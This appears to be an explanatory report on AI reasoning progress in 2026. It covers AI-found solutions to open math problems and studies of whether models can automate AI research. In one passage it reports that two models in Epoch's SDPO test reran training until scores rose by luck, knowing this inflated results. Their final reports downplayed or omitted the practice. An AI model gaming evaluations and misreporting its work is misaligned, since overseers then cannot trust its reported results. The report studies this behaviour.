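Separate preparation for each test can't easily explain all of the later rises. Within a single month, GPT-6 Astra scored nearly perfectly on FrontierMath Tier 4 and did well on games that involve no mathematics or language. OpenAI could have prepared the model for both, but memorising items can't explain its success on the withheld games, and a rival without access to the FrontierMath problems had already reached a similar level.

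Companies' priorities do show in their models' scores. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that, relative to their overall level, Anthropic's models have done better at software engineering and worse at mathematics in most generations. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's overall index but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on software. Practice on a subject would produce such differences if it raised ability in that subject more than in others. The differences are small compared with the progress both companies' models have made in both subjects.

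Some of the ability therefore transfers, at least to new problems in formats that developers know and, in the games, to rules that a model has to discover. It is much less certain how well the ability transfers to a format nobody has seen, because a test can measure that only once. ARC Prize and Epoch can withhold their items for years, but they have to publish the format to explain the score.

It is also becoming harder to write tests that are difficult for models. In May 2026, Epoch's Greg Burnham argued that the makers of reasoning tests would have to give up at least one of four things: problems in text alone, short tasks, easy grading, or the assumption that human experts do better than models. Epoch's next benchmark, described in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), gives up the assumption about human experts by using 68 problems that no mathematician had solved.

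## What do unsolved problems and research tasks add?

An unsolved problem has no known solution that could leak into training data, so contamination can't explain a model's success on one. In 2026, models solved several famous open problems in mathematics. Most of these solutions come with a version in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A small program accepts a Lean proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. This avoids the main weakness of final-answer grading, which gives credit for a right answer even if the argument is faulty. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the original problem, because Lean would also accept a proof of an easier statement.

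### Ten thousand agents and a vortex

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time, even though viscosity, a fluid's internal friction, tends to even out its motion. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

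OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) proves that such a "blowup" can happen. A smooth outside force sets a resting fluid in motion, and the fluid forms a vortex that spirals inward, stretches and speeds up without limit, while the total energy stays finite.

OpenAI used an unreleased model that it describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Many copies worked as agents that could exchange messages, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Staff asked some groups to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to find a blowup. Staff also set easier problems, and nearly 100 agents solved one of these in about 50 hours by showing that the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, can blow up without any outside force.

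Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Staff also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to share each group's most useful ideas with the others. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version.

The agents therefore found the argument, but people decided which problem deserved the effort and which ideas to spread. Quanta Magazine describes the agents as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. OpenAI says the follow-up prompts drew on the agents' intermediate results.

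### Who had the idea first?

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had been studying the same question for about a year. According to Scientific American, they used Anthropic's models to explore an approach by the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. On 15 August they proved that the Euler equations can blow up.

OpenAI started work on 1 September after its researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. Live Science reported that month that, according to Buckmaster, OpenAI took up the method after hearing about the pair's unpublished work. OpenAI replies that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release. It says anonymised data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it can't rule this out. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math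 solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) explains that this worries other scientists because they need to know whether they can safely use a company's tools for unpublished discoveries.

The dispute matters more for credit than for what the proof shows about reasoning. OpenAI says the pair had solved the version of the Euler problem that includes an outside force, so the agents apparently had no finished Navier–Stokes proof to copy. Even if they benefited from the pair's approach, they still had to find a blowup that viscosity couldn't prevent. It would be wrong to say they worked without human ideas, but most mathematicians also build on other people's ideas.

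### An operator with no invariant subspace

Anthropic's result of 2 December concerns linear operators, which are rules for transforming vectors. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions, every operator has an eigenvector, a vector that it only multiplies by a number. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), a post on the Spanish blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, explains that the operator therefore maps the line through that vector into itself, which makes the line an invariant subspace.

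In infinitely many dimensions, an operator may have no eigenvector. One example is the operator that shifts a sequence to the right, turning (x₁, x₂, …) into (0, x₁, x₂, …). It still has an invariant subspace, the set of sequences that begin with 0, because shifting any of them gives another sequence that begins with 0. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on a Hilbert space (an infinite-dimensional space with lengths and angles) has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero vector alone and the whole space.

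Claude constructed an operator with no non-trivial closed invariant subspace. Antipov reports in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (2026) that the paper is only five pages long. According to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), an internal research model found the argument, and Anthropic's researchers read it, confirmed it and improved the presentation.

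The auditors rebuilt the Lean version in isolation, found no missing steps, and ran it through three proof checkers, which all accepted it. They also checked that the formal statement was about Hilbert spaces. Mathematicians already had counterexamples for Banach spaces, a broader class that needs lengths but not angles, so a proof about those would not have settled anything new.

### A counterexample that needs only a calculation

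An earlier result can be checked without Lean. In July, Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The conjecture dates from 1939 and concerns maps made of polynomials, such as the one that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y).

The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much the map stretches area or volume near each point. For this map the determinant is 1 everywhere, and subtracting y² from the first coordinate reverses the map. The conjecture was that if a polynomial map's Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map reverses it.

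monkfrom.earth's *A Mathematician Used Claude Fable to Find a Counterexample* describes Fable's counterexample as a map in three variables with a determinant of −2. The map sends three different inputs to the same output, so no map can recover the input from the output. Anyone with algebra software can calculate the determinant and the output for each of the three inputs.

### Which claims do the solutions support?

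These results establish the outcome claim for the problems they cover. They are also strong evidence of transfer to new mathematics, since each solution needed an argument or example that was not in the training data. A model that could only reproduce known answers couldn't have found them. Test preparation alone is therefore no longer a tenable explanation for the leading models' high mathematics scores.

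Fable 5 provides the most direct link between a score and an unsolved problem. It scored 87% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath in June and produced the Jacobian counterexample a month later. The other two results came from unreleased models, so they provide less evidence about any published score.

A proof supports the process claim more than a counterexample does. A Lean proof shows that every step of the finished argument is valid, whereas a bare counterexample could come from a lucky search. Neither shows how the model found its solution. But the Navier–Stokes agents sent 2.7 million messages while trying and combining ideas, which fits Nwadike and colleagues' definition of reasoning as a search through intermediate steps.

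The results don't show that the same ability extends beyond mathematics, where RLVR gives models a great deal of practice. Sutskever's student who practised for 10,000 hours might also prove a new theorem. The results also don't confirm any particular benchmark score, because a developer could inflate a model's AIME score by ten points even if the model can prove theorems.

### Unpublished failures and expensive successes

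OpenAI tried all the open Millennium problems and a few other important ones, but announced solutions only to Navier–Stokes and the Euler problem. Its agents wrote about 300 billion tokens, including about 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. Outsiders don't know how close the other attempts came, and staff cut some of them short to focus on the most promising problem.

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes Claude's failed attempt in August to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. Claude did improve a known lower bound on the share of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis. According to Anthropic, it initially doubted even this result and reached it only after "some encouraging prompts".

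In November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, which he had worked out with Claude. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the proof fills more than 250,000 pages and has a Lean version with millions of lines of code.

Selective publication is less misleading for unsolved problems than for leaderboards. The best of 27 noisy scores is probably too high, but a valid proof remains valid however many attempts failed before it. When those failures go unreported, though, readers can't tell how often a model would succeed on problems of similar difficulty.

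The Navier–Stokes solution also cost far more than an ordinary benchmark run. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios. Willison calculates that all 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, which puts the share for Navier–Stokes at about $6.5 million, though the unreleased model may cost more or less to run. In The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, OpenAI's Noam Brown called it a "very expensive process" but noted that such costs tend to fall.

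This much effort can produce a solution even if each attempt is very unlikely to succeed. If each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the crucial idea, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 10,000 independent agents will find it. OpenAI's agents shared their ideas, so this isn't an estimate of their reliability, but it illustrates why one impressive success is weak evidence of what a single agent will usually do.

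### Rediscovering a training method

Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a machine-learning method as good as one that people had recently invented (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human method, SDPO (*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, 2026), extends RLVR by also using written feedback, such as a program's error messages, to teach the model what went wrong.

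GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 hadn't seen the paper. Each had to improve on a strong existing method with 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment. Owen and Bye reduced this to 15% after accounting for how much Sol's method slowed training and counting only the legitimate part of the gain. Even that part seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

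Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs until one happened to score well. Their reasoning shows that they recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 even wrote that it was repeating the training only "to fish for better checkpoints". Its final report barely touched on the repeated runs, and Sol's left them out altogether.

Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging it, but didn't match the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. These models apparently knew the method but couldn't fully implement it, so inventing it was not the only difficulty.

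The comparison disadvantages the models in one respect, because Epoch chose a human method that had worked, and most human attempts to invent a method presumably fail too. A group of researchers with the same computing budget and no knowledge of SDPO would make a fairer comparison. The results show that the models didn't match a successful human project, but not how they compare with a typical researcher.

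### Six days to write a paper

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents less clearly defined problems. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data differ from the data that a model for tables expects.

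For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, credits for experiments and full web access. The original authors then graded its paper. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave the first paper a 2 and the second a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents handled all the engineering. They fixed crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Their first ideas resembled those of the original authors, but they tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and abandoned them too quickly. The agent working on tables rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left before its original deadline. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such method could work, which one of the original authors called "a huge leap".

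The agents also had models review their drafts. The reviews from their own set-up never recommended acceptance and identified many of the faults that human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their claims. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent, so a shortage of money doesn't explain the result.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had their own preferred approaches. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. These biases could explain a borderline rejection but are less likely to explain scores of 1 and 2. A rerun of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced many of the same failures.

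Sol honestly reported a negative result in that rerun, although it had inflated its results in Epoch's test. The tasks may explain the difference. Epoch gave the model a number to beat, and lucky reruns could raise its score. Kirgis and colleagues asked for a convincing paper, so there was no single score to raise.

### How can both kinds of result be right?

The tasks differ greatly in how easily anyone can tell whether an attempt has succeeded.

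| Task | How to recognise success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, invariant subspace | Lean accepts the proof | Solved |
| Jacobian conjecture | A short calculation | Solved |
| Invent a training method | A score that varies by luck, after expensive training runs | At most 15% of the human gain |
| Write a research paper | Experts read it closely | Both papers rejected |

A reliable check lets a developer make many attempts and keep the few that succeed. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 produces a good result. With 5,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is over 99%, and a perfect checker will find it. Now suppose the attempts are research papers, and the only check is a reviewer who accepts every good paper but also 5% of the bad ones. Out of 5,000 papers, this reviewer would accept about five good ones and 250 bad ones, and someone would still have to read them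 all to find the good ones.

Kirgis and colleagues don't know how good their AI reviewers were, because both papers deserved rejection. The reviewers may have recognised bad research, or they may reject everything. Better automatic reviewers could narrow the gap between the two kinds of task by selecting good work and providing a reward for training.

Open mathematical problems also have a precise question. The Navier–Stokes agents never had to decide what would count as an answer, whereas the agents writing papers had to choose data, judge whether an experiment was strong enough and recognise when to start again. Epoch's task lies in between because it had a numerical target, but each test of an idea was expensive and a useless method could score well by luck.

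AI can help a great deal when a research task has a clear measure of success. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that others reached in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The people supplied some of the judgement, so the pilot doesn't test what the model can do alone.

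Part of the gap may come from differences between the models rather than the tasks. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model was newer and stronger than any that Kirgis and colleagues tested. They also report that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research, which may have lowered its result in Epoch's study. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that these abilities are getting harder to measure. The results from July and October may therefore understate what the newest models can do.

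### Best results and ordinary work

A model's best results help show whether it can ever reason its way to something new, but someone who wants to give it work every day needs to know how it usually performs. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) measured usual performance in *We tried to automate Epoch* by giving models tasks from Epoch's own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grading them by the standards Epoch sets for people. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65%.

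In November, Epoch tested six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although those two lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The index may rank the models correctly and still make them seem better at an ordinary job than they would be.
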